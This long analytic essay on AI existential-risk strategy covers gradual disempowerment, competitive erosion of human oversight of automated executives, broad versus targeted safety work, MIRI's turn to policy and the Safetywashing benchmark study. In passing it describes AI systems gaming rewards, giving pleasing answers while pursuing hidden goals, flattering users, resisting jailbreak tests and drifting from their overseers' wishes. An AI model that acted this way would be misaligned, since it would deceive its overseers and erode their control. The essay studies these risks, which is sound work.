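The story is more convincing if people give up control willingly. A board might meet its automated chief executive every week to correct its decisions. If a rival board drops these meetings and its company starts winning more contracts, the first board might tell its own system to act without them too, even though the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Each system would have followed its instructions, yet the boards would all have given up meetings that each preferred to keep if the others did. Critics would still call a system misaligned if it drifted ever further from what its board wanted, even if it had begun by following instructions.

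How quickly this happens depends on the cost of keeping people in charge. Suppose one company reinvests 99 per cent of its profits and another reinvests 95 per cent, spending the rest on human needs. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, then by the time the first company has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown

10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900-fold.

The considerate company has fallen behind but is not close to disappearing. Critics use this kind of reasoning to argue that competition alone is too weak to eliminate human values. But the calculation assumes that looking after people costs a small share of profit. If it instead makes the company slightly slower, and customers give each contract to whoever answers first, the company could lose nearly every contract.

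### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and five co-authors set out a broader version of the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They assume no sudden jump in what AI can do and no AI system that seizes power. Their argument has six steps:

1. People live within large societal systems, such as economies and governments, which they influence and which shape their future. These systems satisfy human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
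2. People keep the systems serving them in two ways. They make deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and they supply labour and thought that the systems need. The importance of the second is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, people lose influence of both kinds, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
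4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. A company can use its wealth to influence regulation, for example, and then use favourable regulation to become wealthier.
6. If several systems drift in this way, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of this kind as an existential catastrophe.

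The second and third steps make AI different from earlier causes of inequality. Powerful people have often ignored everyone else's wishes, but they have always needed other people to grow food, keep accounts and carry weapons.

### From lost jobs to lost leverage

The relationship between a state and its citizens shows how this could happen step by step. Companies first replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. Wages shrink as a share of national income, so the government collects less tax from them. It taxes the profits of AI companies instead, and its total revenue may even rise.

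When most of the government's money came from workers, it had a financial reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, whatever its ministers thought of them. It now has a stronger reason to keep the data centres running and to stop the AI companies from moving abroad.

Citizens also lose the power that comes from refusing to work or to obey orders. A general strike can bring down a government because the country stops working, but it achieves little in a country that runs without the strikers. Officials and soldiers who refuse an order also achieve little if AI systems could carry it out instead. People can still vote, but the companies have more money for lobbying, and AI-generated material increasingly shapes what voters believe. As citizens lose influence, they find it harder to insist on a share of the profits, which further reduces their influence.

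No AI system has to disobey anyone for this to happen. The company's systems make it profitable and the government's systems collect taxes efficiently.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people lose their leverage over the state when it no longer depends on their taxes. Pensioners do little paid work and cannot strike, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one after oil made the state rich. So strong institutions can preserve people's influence after the state's financial need for them has fallen. But pensioners and Norwegians live in countries that still need millions of workers, soldiers and officials, so neither example shows what would happen if that need almost disappeared. Voters could also arrange for everyone to own shares in AI companies, or for the state to tax the companies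 and distribute the money, but they would have to do so while they still had the influence to protect the arrangement.

### Accumulating harms

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises another account of AI catastrophe, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative model. She contrasts it with "decisive" accounts of one abrupt and terrible event. In her model, AI causes many less severe harms that gradually weaken economic and political systems, until a shock that society could once have absorbed sets off an irreversible collapse. She groups these harms as manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights.

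Kasirzadeh's account ends with society breaking down. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the state may work very efficiently, but as Jedlička puts their view, it has no means of democratic participation. A programme that made power grids and elections more resilient would address much of Kasirzadeh's concern. It might do nothing about Kulveit's, because a resilient system can still serve someone other than the public.

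The accumulative model also makes it harder to dismiss smaller harms as irrelevant to existential risk, since each may leave society less able to handle the next. But societies recover from many shocks, so not every present harm is a step towards extinction. The argument needs evidence that damage builds up faster than societies can repair it.

### Would aligned AI solve the problem?

Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Part of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. If an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants without causing obvious harm, people could still become powerless in a world full of aligned systems. For example, a minister's loyal AI adviser might help the minister stay in office by making protest less effective. If an aligned system is one that acts on what humanity as a whole would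 want after careful thought, gradual disempowerment is almost impossible by definition, but such a system is far harder to build.

There was a similar exchange in the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. One commenter called the current technical plans "necessary but not sufficient" and said nobody knew what to do even if those plans fully succeeded. Another replied that corrigibility would solve exactly this problem, but noted that researchers use the word in very different senses. In the simplest sense, a corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off, which would be of little help to a country that could no longer feed itself without the system. A system that was corrigible in a stronger sense would also try to keep people able to correct it, and might warn them long before they became that dependent.

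*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for dealing with gradual disempowerment later. If an AI system or a small group of people were about to seize power, others might not notice the danger until it was too late, and a powerful opponent would try to defeat any response. Gradual disempowerment would leave people time to study it, and they could use AI systems to help unless those systems were severely misaligned. The essay also warns that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

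This argument has some force because relatively few parties would have to agree. A handful of governments have authority over most of the leading AI companies. They regulate businesses for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and they have so far avoided nuclear war. If each leader had an honest and very capable adviser that told them competition was likely to kill everyone, including them, the leaders would have a strong reason to negotiate.

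But good advice does not always lead to action. Scientists have given governments detailed warnings about climate change for decades, and the response has been too small for the problem. Nuclear war threatens leaders with sudden personal ruin, whereas climate damage arrives slowly and falls largely on other people. Gradual disempowerment would be more like climate change for most of its course, and the people best placed to stop it might be gaining from it.

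Honest advisers may not be enough inside a company either. Suppose an AI system truthfully tells its owners that it can build a faster successor with a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. The owners fear a rival, so they tell it to go ahead, and it does. If the same choice comes up seven times with the same odds, the chance that every successor is aligned falls to 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent.

The critics still have a good case for putting alignment first. Nearly every hopeful response relies on AI systems that give honest advice, and in most of the disaster stories somebody trusts a system they shouldn't have. But the critics have not shown that alignment will be enough. Waiting is also riskier than *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests, because people may lose the ability to respond while they are still learning about the problem. Detailed policies can wait until the danger is better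 understood, but laws that preserve voters' control over public money, or a board's right to overrule its software, are easier to secure while people still have leverage.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe a society that hardly reacts. He argues that both include only feedback loops that make the danger worse and leave out negative feedback, in which a growing problem provokes a response that slows or reverses it. He thinks such responses make the smooth slide into powerlessness unlikely.

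Jedlička's historical cases include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which rural labourers attacked threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also imagines a lasting political conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced.

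Resistance could begin before AI is capable of causing the feared harm. A bank can collapse because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money, even if its finances are sound. Jedlička argues that beliefs about AI can change events in the same way. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when society's response to an expected breakthrough becomes strong enough to redirect AI's development. If people expect AI to disempower them, their response might then prevent it.

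Countries would also react differently. The European Union has a stronger tradition of employment protection and social security than the United States, while in China the Communist Party tightly controls deployment. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different political results. Critch's story suggests a limit to these differences, because a country that profits from looser rules can put pressure on a stricter one.

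The history supports Jedlička's side less than it may seem to. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. In most earlier conflicts, workers also had something to withhold. The screenwriters could strike because studios needed scripts. Gradual disempowerment would weaken this kind of bargaining power, so resistance would have to succeed before employers and states could do without the people resisting. According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

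People might also have little wish to resist, because their standard of living could rise while they lose influence, leaving them without a grievance to organise around. In a faster version of Critch's story, most people are delighted when automated organisations house and feed much of the world for free and give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from seeking regulation.

Jedlička's argument gives stronger reason to consider a wider range of futures than to expect a safer one. Conflict could halt a dangerous development, but a failed revolt could strengthen the people it was meant to remove. He allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves just because they have often done so before.

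### Work on the interactions

Kulveit and colleagues want research on how to protect human influence, how to estimate how far people have been disempowered, and how large numbers of AI systems and institutions affect one another. Some of this work is technical, such as multi-agent reinforcement learning, which Critch points to. Researchers in that field train several AI systems in a shared environment and observe whether they form alliances or exhaust a common resource. Critch complained in 2021 that these researchers and those concerned with existential risk barely overlapped. Sceptics answer that well-aligned AI could do much of this research later, and that the harder agreements are the ones people must reach with each other before then.

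Zwetsloot and Dafoe stress agreements between competing companies or countries. When competition pushes everyone towards a risk, one careful party may lose ground without reducing the risk, so the parties have to change course together. They need a shared definition of the problem, an agreed limit, a way to detect violations and a credible punishment. The Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that governments can sometimes manage this. Its signatories knew which chemicals to restrict, whereas governments that wanted to limit "too much dependence on AI" would first have to agree on what to measure.

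Familiar statistics could be misleading. In the Production Web scenario, output rises and prices fall while people lose control, and there is no harm under American-style competition law because consumers are better off. Models do not yet make up for this weakness in the statistics. Jedlička criticises a 2025 model of AI self-improvement by Ishizaki and Sugiyama for assuming that nothing apart from limited resources disrupts progress. His own paper lists social mechanisms that could change the course of events, but he says he has not turned them into a systematic procedure for building scenarios.

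Measuring influence directly would be more useful. Researchers could track how much of a government's revenue comes from wages, how often company boards reverse decisions made by AI, and what happens when voters demand something that AI companies oppose. If the share of revenue from wages shrank and voters could still raise taxes on those companies, that would suggest political power depends less on labour than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

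## What is the case for working on specific technical problems?

Most hopeful replies to gradual disempowerment rely on AI systems that give honest advice and let people correct them. Supporters of the direct approach point out that nobody yet knows how to build such a system once it is much more capable than its builders. If no method exists for aligning a very capable system, even a careful, well-run company with no competitors can only stay safe by not building one.

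Older technologies support this view. Steam boilers became safer only once engineers understood why they exploded. Inspectors can reject a bad pipe joint on a submarine because engineers know what a sound joint looks like and how to test one. Even an organisation as strict as SUBSAFE could not certify that a very capable AI system had no hidden harmful goals, because its inspectors would have no comparable test.

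A rough calculation suggests that technical work matters most when researchers are less likely to find an alignment method than developers are to use one. Suppose a safe outcome requires both, and the method must be found in time. If the chance of finding it is 10 per cent, and the chance that developers then use it is 50 per cent, the chance of a safe outcome is 5 per cent. Ensuring that developers would use the method raises this to 10 per cent, while ensuring that researchers find it in time raises it to 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, and swapping them would favour work on the developers instead. The calculation also ignores how hard each improvement would be and the possibility that developers hold off building the system.

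Technical progress can also make organisations behave better. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* describes a hope that cautious developers will join forces until they outnumber reckless ones and can slow or stop them. Standards and monitoring would help, and so would alignment research, because it makes caution easier for everyone. A company in a race is more likely to adopt a safety measure that delays it by a week than one that delays it by a year.

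### Causal steps and causal paths

Philosophers who write about the distant future face a similar choice. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Nick Beckstead argued that the course our descendants take over millions, billions and trillions of years matters most in expectation. In a July 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, he discussed how people might influence that course. *Targeted* interventions address specific pivotal challenges and opportunities, while *broad* interventions improve humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them. Research on how to stop an AI system from deceiving its supervisors is targeted, while promoting peace is broad.

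The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes two features of an intervention that the word "broad" can blur. (The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.) These are the number of causal steps between the work and its effect, and the number of separate causal paths to that effect. Giving out bed nets saves lives through one path with three steps: somebody distributes the net, a family hangs it up, and it keeps mosquitoes off. Peace could reduce existential risk through countless paths, each with many steps.

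The two features can come apart, as some further examples show.

| | Few causal paths | Many causal paths |
|---|---|---|
| **Few causal steps** | Bed nets, which prevent mosquito bites | Offline backups, which help after a cyberattack, a fire or a faulty update |
| **Many causal steps** | A campaign for a law that would make companies test for one dangerous capability | Promoting peace |

A direct approach to AI risk usually has few steps between the work and the reduction in risk, which makes the work easier to check. It also usually has few paths to reducing risk, so it depends more heavily on a correct guess about what will go wrong.

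### Checking the steps, and research drift

One argument for working on specific technical problems is that the results are easier to measure. A charity can count the mosquito nets it delivers, visit homes to see whether families have hung them up, and compare malaria rates. If the project fails, the charity can find out where. Similarly, a researcher who trains a model to flag unfamiliar inputs can show it some and count how many it flags. A workshop meant to improve safety culture has to change what researchers believe, then what they work on, then whom their laboratories promote, then what those laboratories release. The organisers can easily count attendees, but they will struggle to show that the workshop changed any release decision.

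A longer chain of steps also has more points where it can fail. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, a three-step project succeeds about 51 per cent of the time and an eight-step project about 17 per cent. Extra paths can make up for this, since with five independent eight-step paths, the chance that at least one works is about 60 per cent, higher than for the three-step project. But this calculation doesn't hold if the paths share a step. If all five begin with the same workshop and it persuades nobody, all five fail.

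Hendrycks and his co-author argue for systemic work, but they concede in their 2022 posts that indirect research can drift because it is less closely tied to its original purpose, especially if the people doing it never cared much about that purpose. Even researchers who began by worrying about existential risk may come to pursue a stand-in goal that no longer matters. Hendrycks and his co-author therefore ask researchers and funders who care about existential risk to keep checking that the work is still relevant.

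Suppose a foundation funds reliability research because it hopes that engineers who study rare failures will become more careful about AI in general. The researchers create a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, and compete for the highest score. Five years later the scores are excellent and the field has its own conferences, but nobody has checked whether any AI company has become more careful. The foundation could have checked every year, but that takes money and expert staff, and a fair comparison with direct work should include that cost.

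The advantage of a short chain is smaller for existential risk than for malaria, because researchers cannot check the last step, which is whether results from today's models carry over to far more capable ones. For the same reason, direct research can drift away from the problems that matter. Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that most alignment research avoids the core difficulties or assumes them away. If he is right, many researchers have been working on problems that they could explain in a sentence but whose solutions would not have saved anyone.

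Asking for a short, simple *theory of impact* (an account of how a piece of work would reduce risk) can also exclude good research. Hendrycks and his co-author note that some of these accounts make sense only to people who know the area well. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee defended this kind of work, saying that the institute did not want to limit itself to projects with an obvious short chain to impact. Another commenter asked which of its past projects had succeeded, and how anyone could tell. The employee named two successes, one of them the institute's theoretical work on how agents reason, and one ambitious research push that had produced essentially nothing. When asked what this implied for future projects, the employee answered candidly but could not offer a comparison that would help an outsider judge them, which left donors to rely on the institute's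 judgement.

### The argument from neglect

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a different case for targeted work in *The Precipice* (2020). According to the EA Forum entry, Ord points out that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones. He argues that people may reasonably disagree about which kind is more effective, but the funding gap is so large that most of them should still favour targeted work.

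The argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose every doubling of a field's budget *x* reduces risk by the same amount. The total benefit then grows with the logarithm of the budget:

benefit = a × ln(x)

Here *a* represents how effective the field is. The *marginal value* of the field, the extra risk reduction bought by one more dollar, is

a / x

If the broad field spends 20,000 times as much as the targeted one and the two are equally effective, an extra dollar does 20,000 times as much good in the targeted field. To match that, broad work would need an *a* 20,000 times larger. Ord's ratio matters because few people who favour broad work would claim an advantage that large.

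There is also reason to expect the neglect to last. The careers charity 80,000 Hours argues in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* that political and economic systems neglect future people because they cannot vote or buy things. A government can please parents at the next election by spending money on schools, but slightly lowering the chance of human extinction mostly helps people who do not yet exist.

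The main weakness of Ord's ratio, when applied to AI, is that it compares targeted work with a broad category that includes things like education, science and peace. Someone deciding whether to study alignment is more likely to be weighing it against work on safety culture, insurance or agreements between AI companies. Those fields are small too, as the modest British grants for systemic AI safety suggest, while AI companies pay for some technical safety research themselves because customers want models that follow instructions. The ratio's age is a smaller problem. Concern about AI has grown a great deal since 2020, but even if targeted work had grown tenfold while broad spending stood still, the gap would still be a factor of thousands. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to work on AI risk in particular, but it doesn't help much in choosing between direct and systemic approaches.

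The assumption that returns diminish steadily may also be wrong. The first dollar spent on a safety inspection often does the most good, because the inspector looks at the worst hazard first. Alignment may be more like a bridge, which is useless until it reaches the other side. If only a complete method protects anyone, a small field could spend money for years without reducing the risk, and the next dollar would not be valuable just because the field is neglected. Funders who score a problem by its importance and neglectedness usually score its tractability as well, and alignment may be neglected partly because it is so hard.

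### Preparing for what nobody can foresee

The case for broad work is strongest when nobody can predict the details of a problem. The EA Forum entry quotes Beckstead's example of someone in 1500 who reads a novel featuring a telephone and wants future generations to communicate as well as possible over long distances. Designing telephones would be pointless, because this person knows nothing about electricity. Becoming a teacher, or resisting threats to the advance of science, would do more to help the people who eventually invent the telephone. The writer Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman of the same period who resolves to prevent the end of humanity and spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. He would have contributed more by working, investing or making scientific discoveries.

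Ord replies that such comparisons can mislead. Most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. Branwen's Englishman had no comparable technology to make safer, whereas AI researchers can already run experiments on real models. The thought experiments also assume a wait of several centuries, so they are less relevant to a technology that may be only years away.

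Long-term planning depends on prediction, and studies consistently find that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach. The philosopher Christian Tarsney reviews these studies in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their choices affect the far future, which Tarsney takes to begin a thousand years from now. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic experts, accuracy declined towards chance about five years out, although it stayed significantly above chance. Another team concluded that long-term forecasts do worse than a random guess. Tarsney cautions that many of the forecasts in these studies were vague or that their difficulty was hard to assess. In a talk, *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, he added that there is essentially no evidence of people making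 accurate and interesting predictions more than a century ahead.

Tarsney sets aside moral objections, assumes that people should maximise expected value, and models how quickly the predictable effects of an action fade. He concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust if people are willing to act on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on those probabilities.

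This worry applies unevenly to AI safety. Ord argues in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that people can affect the distant future by aiming at a near-term event, because an existential catastrophe could happen in our own time, would rule out recovery, and is something people could prevent by acting together. A researcher trying to prevent one needs to predict what a dangerous system will be like when somebody builds it, which is far easier than predicting the next million years but can still be too hard. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AI would match people across a wide range of tasks, and their median answer was nine years away, further ahead than the five years at which Tetlock's experts were already close to guessing.

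Avoiding extinction once is also not enough to secure the far future, because a later catastrophe could still end humanity permanently. Tarsney points out that the value of changing the world's course depends partly on how long the better state lasts. Solving one alignment problem would be worth less if humanity soon destroyed itself in some other way, so the full value of targeted work depends on others doing broad work.

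In the 2020 podcast *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues), Todd, then head of 80,000 Hours, explained how people who agree that the coming decades are crucial can still disagree about whether to target specific problems. He said that people who think they know what the key events will be should work on those events, while others can reduce *risk factors*, conditions that make many catastrophes more likely. His example was war between great powers, which would make it harder for countries to cooperate against other dangers. He added that Ord ranks unknown risks highly, which is a reason for Ord to support some broad work too.

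### The early bet on reinforcement learning

AI safety researchers have already had to guess which technology to prepare for. A few of the first saw *reinforcement learning* as the most promising route to AI with human-level general ability, and their community put a very large share of its resources into it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, receiving rewards when its actions lead to good results. A program might learn a video game by playing it millions of times to improve its score. Some of these researchers also encouraged colleagues who studied deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to work in reinforcement-learning settings, since almost any learning problem can be expressed as a reinforcement-learning problem.

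Most machine-learning researchers, meanwhile, were concentrating on deep learning more generally, which led to the large language models behind today's chatbots. Hendrycks and his co-author call the safety community's early allocation of research effort obviously suboptimal. Starting on deep learning earlier would have given safety researchers problems that were easier to make progress on and taught them more about the systems companies later built. The two authors blame the decision to concentrate so much effort on one approach and recommend spreading research across several.

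Their verdict dates from 2022 and now looks somewhat harsh. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a standard part of training language models, first to make answers more helpful and later to improve reasoning. The early researchers correctly anticipated several problems that apply directly to these models, such as systems that find ways to earn a reward without doing what their designers wanted. But they were wrong about the kind of system in which these problems would appear. Much of their work dealt with agents that learned from scratch in simple simulated worlds, whereas a language model is first trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

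That difference helps settle how much unpredictability should count against direct work. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a critic quoted a review by Clara Collier, who wrote that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had doubted neural networks for years and later admitted he was wrong, but had kept his conclusions about the danger. A MIRI employee replied that the choice of technology had never mattered to the argument. On Yudkowsky's view, we can be confident that a sufficiently powerful system would be hard to make safe however people built it, just as we can be confident that a strong chess program will win without predicting its moves.

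The critics reasonably answered that some systems might be unsafe without killing everyone, and some might behave like tools with no goals of their own. Finding out which kind people are building requires detailed knowledge of how the technology works. The chess comparison might justify working on alignment, but it does not help anyone design a method, because a method has to work on a particular kind of system.

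Hendrycks and his co-author accept that the balance between broad and targeted work changes as AI develops. Alignment experiments would have been little use before deep learning existed, so broad work was clearly the better choice then. Researchers can test targeted methods once they have systems that resemble the dangerous ones. The two authors also want some targeted methods ready before anyone knows they are needed, because AI systems can gain new abilities without warning.

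### When pessimism leads away from technical research

Someone can believe that alignment is unsolved and essential and still reasonably choose to work on something else. MIRI held that belief for about twenty years and then moved most of its effort elsewhere.

Yudkowsky founded the organisation with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. He concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003. It later spent several years building communities of people concerned about existential risk, and then worked on the theory of agents. In 2017 it began an alignment research programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

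MIRI began to scale back its alignment research around that time and moved into policy and public communication in 2023. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* called these its new top priority. By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) was telling donors that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now believed that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments agreed to suspend the most advanced AI research.

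In the strategy update, Bourgon gives two reasons for the change. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and it had become more hopeful about politics. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a halt was the magazine's most-read page for a week, prominent AI scientists were publicly warning of extinction, and US senators had invited Bourgon to a forum on AI. MIRI's first choice is an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wants governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decide they must.

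MIRI had come to think that the chance of finding a method in time was very low and that more research would barely raise it. It therefore turned to a possibility that the earlier calculation leaves out, that developers do not build the system. An agreement not to build it could also give researchers more time. Bourgon writes that alignment research is unlikely to succeed unless policy provides that time, and MIRI has continued some of the research.

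MIRI's new work takes a systemic approach because it acts on governments, but it remains targeted because it aims mainly at one foreseen result. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from its governance team, covers a wider set of dangers, including misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule. A halt could reduce several of these dangers at once. But achieving one would take a long series of political steps, and failure at any step could mean the effort accomplishes little. Bourgon thinks such efforts are very unlikely to succeed, and chose them because every other plan he knew of looked worse.

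The failure of MIRI's research programme is good evidence about that programme but weaker evidence about groups that run experiments on current models, whose methods MIRI distrusts but did not use. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and Bourgon himself describes its research niches as unusual and constrained. Its pessimism would also be much less convincing if AI systems could do a large share of the alignment research themselves.

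One staff member, who added a dissent to the update, supported a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI was still better at research and wanted it to hire more people to do experiments. Over the next one to three years, the dissenter expected persuading AI companies and building scientific agreement to do more good than major new regulation. A reader was harsher in the comments, predicting that MIRI would fail to gain much political influence but would discourage people from technical work.

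The dissenter also suggested research that would serve both aims. Regulators need measurements to set safety standards, and nobody has yet worked out which measurements would show that an AI system is safe enough to release. Solving part of that problem would be technical work with a short, checkable chain of steps leading to lower risk, and a government could write the result into law.

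## Can work that makes AI safer today also make it more dangerous later?

A direct project can work as planned and still leave people no safer if it also makes AI systems more capable and brings dangerous ones closer. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this side effect, a gain in general capabilities from safety work, a *capabilities externality*. In economics, an externality is an effect on people outside a deal, such as the smoke that a factory's neighbours breathe.

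They explain the idea by comparing three models. Model A is the starting point. Model B does better than A on a safety metric and has the same general capabilities. Model C matches B's safety score, but only because its developers made it more capable overall. With invented scores, the comparison might look like this:

| | General capability | Unfamiliar inputs flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
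| **Model A** | 60 | 70 |
| **Model B** | 60 | 80 |
| **Model C** | 80 | 80 |

Judging only by the last column, B and C are equally successful. But if ordinary models flag five more inputs for every ten points of capability, without any special safety work, then C is only as safe as its capability would predict, while B is safer. C's extra capability might help it avoid accidents or do more damage, so its effect on overall risk is unclear.

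Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to judge safety work by the balance between safety and general capabilities. A useful test is whether a method improves safety by more than ordinary progress would have. This is more useful than the "safety-capabilities ratio" they also mention, because both scales are arbitrary and dividing one score by the other would mean little. In their plot of image-recognition models, the more accurate models were generally better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improved detection without much change in accuracy, as model B does.

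Work on safety and work on capabilities can each advance the other. Training a model on more data makes it more accurate and often more robust. Work on truthfulness can make a model more honest, better *calibrated* (its stated confidence matches how often it is right), or more accurate, which is a general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers who want a clear safety gain to focus on calibration and honesty.

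### The *Safetywashing* study

Both men later joined a larger team for *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which checked how often safety tests favor models like C. The paper compared language models on roughly two dozen safety measures. It covered 27 base models, which had learned only to predict text, and 26 chat models, which had been trained further to follow instructions. It also ran a smaller set of comparisons on image models.

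They first needed a single number for capability. They collected each model's scores on 12 standard tests of skills such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and rescaled the tests so that each had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most:

capability score = w₁ × (test 1) + w₂ × (test 2) + … + w₁₂ × (test 12)

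This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation among chat models and 78 per cent among base models. The team then ranked the models by capability and by each safety measure, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. They reversed the safety measures where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

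For comparison, American students' scores on the SAT and ACT mathematics tests, which measure much the same thing, correlate at about 0.82. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. The team called anything below 0.40 low. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Safety measure | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 0.89 |
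| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions chosen to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in supervision research | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another chatbot | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
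| Three kinds of jailbreak | Resisting prompts designed to get around refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capabilities and with the computing power used in training. The weapons result is almost true by definition, since a model that knows more chemistry also knows more dangerous chemistry. The ethics results are more surprising, because more capable models recognised moral considerations better but behaved no better in the games and flattered users more. The team suggested that tests of knowledge may track capability more than tests of behaviour do, but warned researchers to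 measure the correlation rather than assume it.

Calibration shows how a safety score can end up measuring capability. Suppose one model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and always reports 60 per cent confidence, while another answers 95 per cent correctly and always reports 95 per cent confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds the calibration error to a second term, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that an answer is right. The first model scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05. The second model's score is about five times better only because it answers more questions correctly. In the team's data, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

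Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Companies may do it to look responsible and researchers to win grants, sometimes without meaning to mislead anyone. For example, the bias test BBQ includes questions whose answers follow from the text. Its designers added these only for contrast with the ambiguous questions, and scores on them correlated with capability at 0.77. According to the paper, Google DeepMind still reported such results as a measure of safety.

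These correlations show that more capable models tend to score better on certain safety tests. They don't show whether safety work makes models more capable, which is what a capabilities externality is. For example, a developer could raise a model's TruthfulQA score by correcting its answers to common misconceptions one by one, without improving its mathematics. The correlations are better evidence about which safety problems will shrink on their own as companies build larger models. The team advises safety researchers to work on the problems that will persist instead, which is sensible if the test captures the property that matters.

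Ren and colleagues went further and called alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research. Their data don't support so strong a claim. The two alignment tests they examined, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, measure which answers people or automated graders like. Alignment theorists worry about systems that give pleasing answers while pursuing other goals, which neither test would detect.

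### Tests on newer models

The chat models in the 2024 study included Llama 3 and Mixtral, which newer models have long since overtaken. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) covered more ground, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were kept for the main analysis. It again found that some safety tests tracked capability. On tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, the models' rankings were more closely related to their capability rankings than to their rankings on other tests of the same safety property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The findings held when models released before and after October 2024 were analysed separately.

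Their study also found that tests in which a language model grades free-text answers tended to rank models in a similar order, even when the tests were supposed to measure different properties. This complicates the earlier study, because a correlation between a safety test and a capability test may partly reflect the tests' design.

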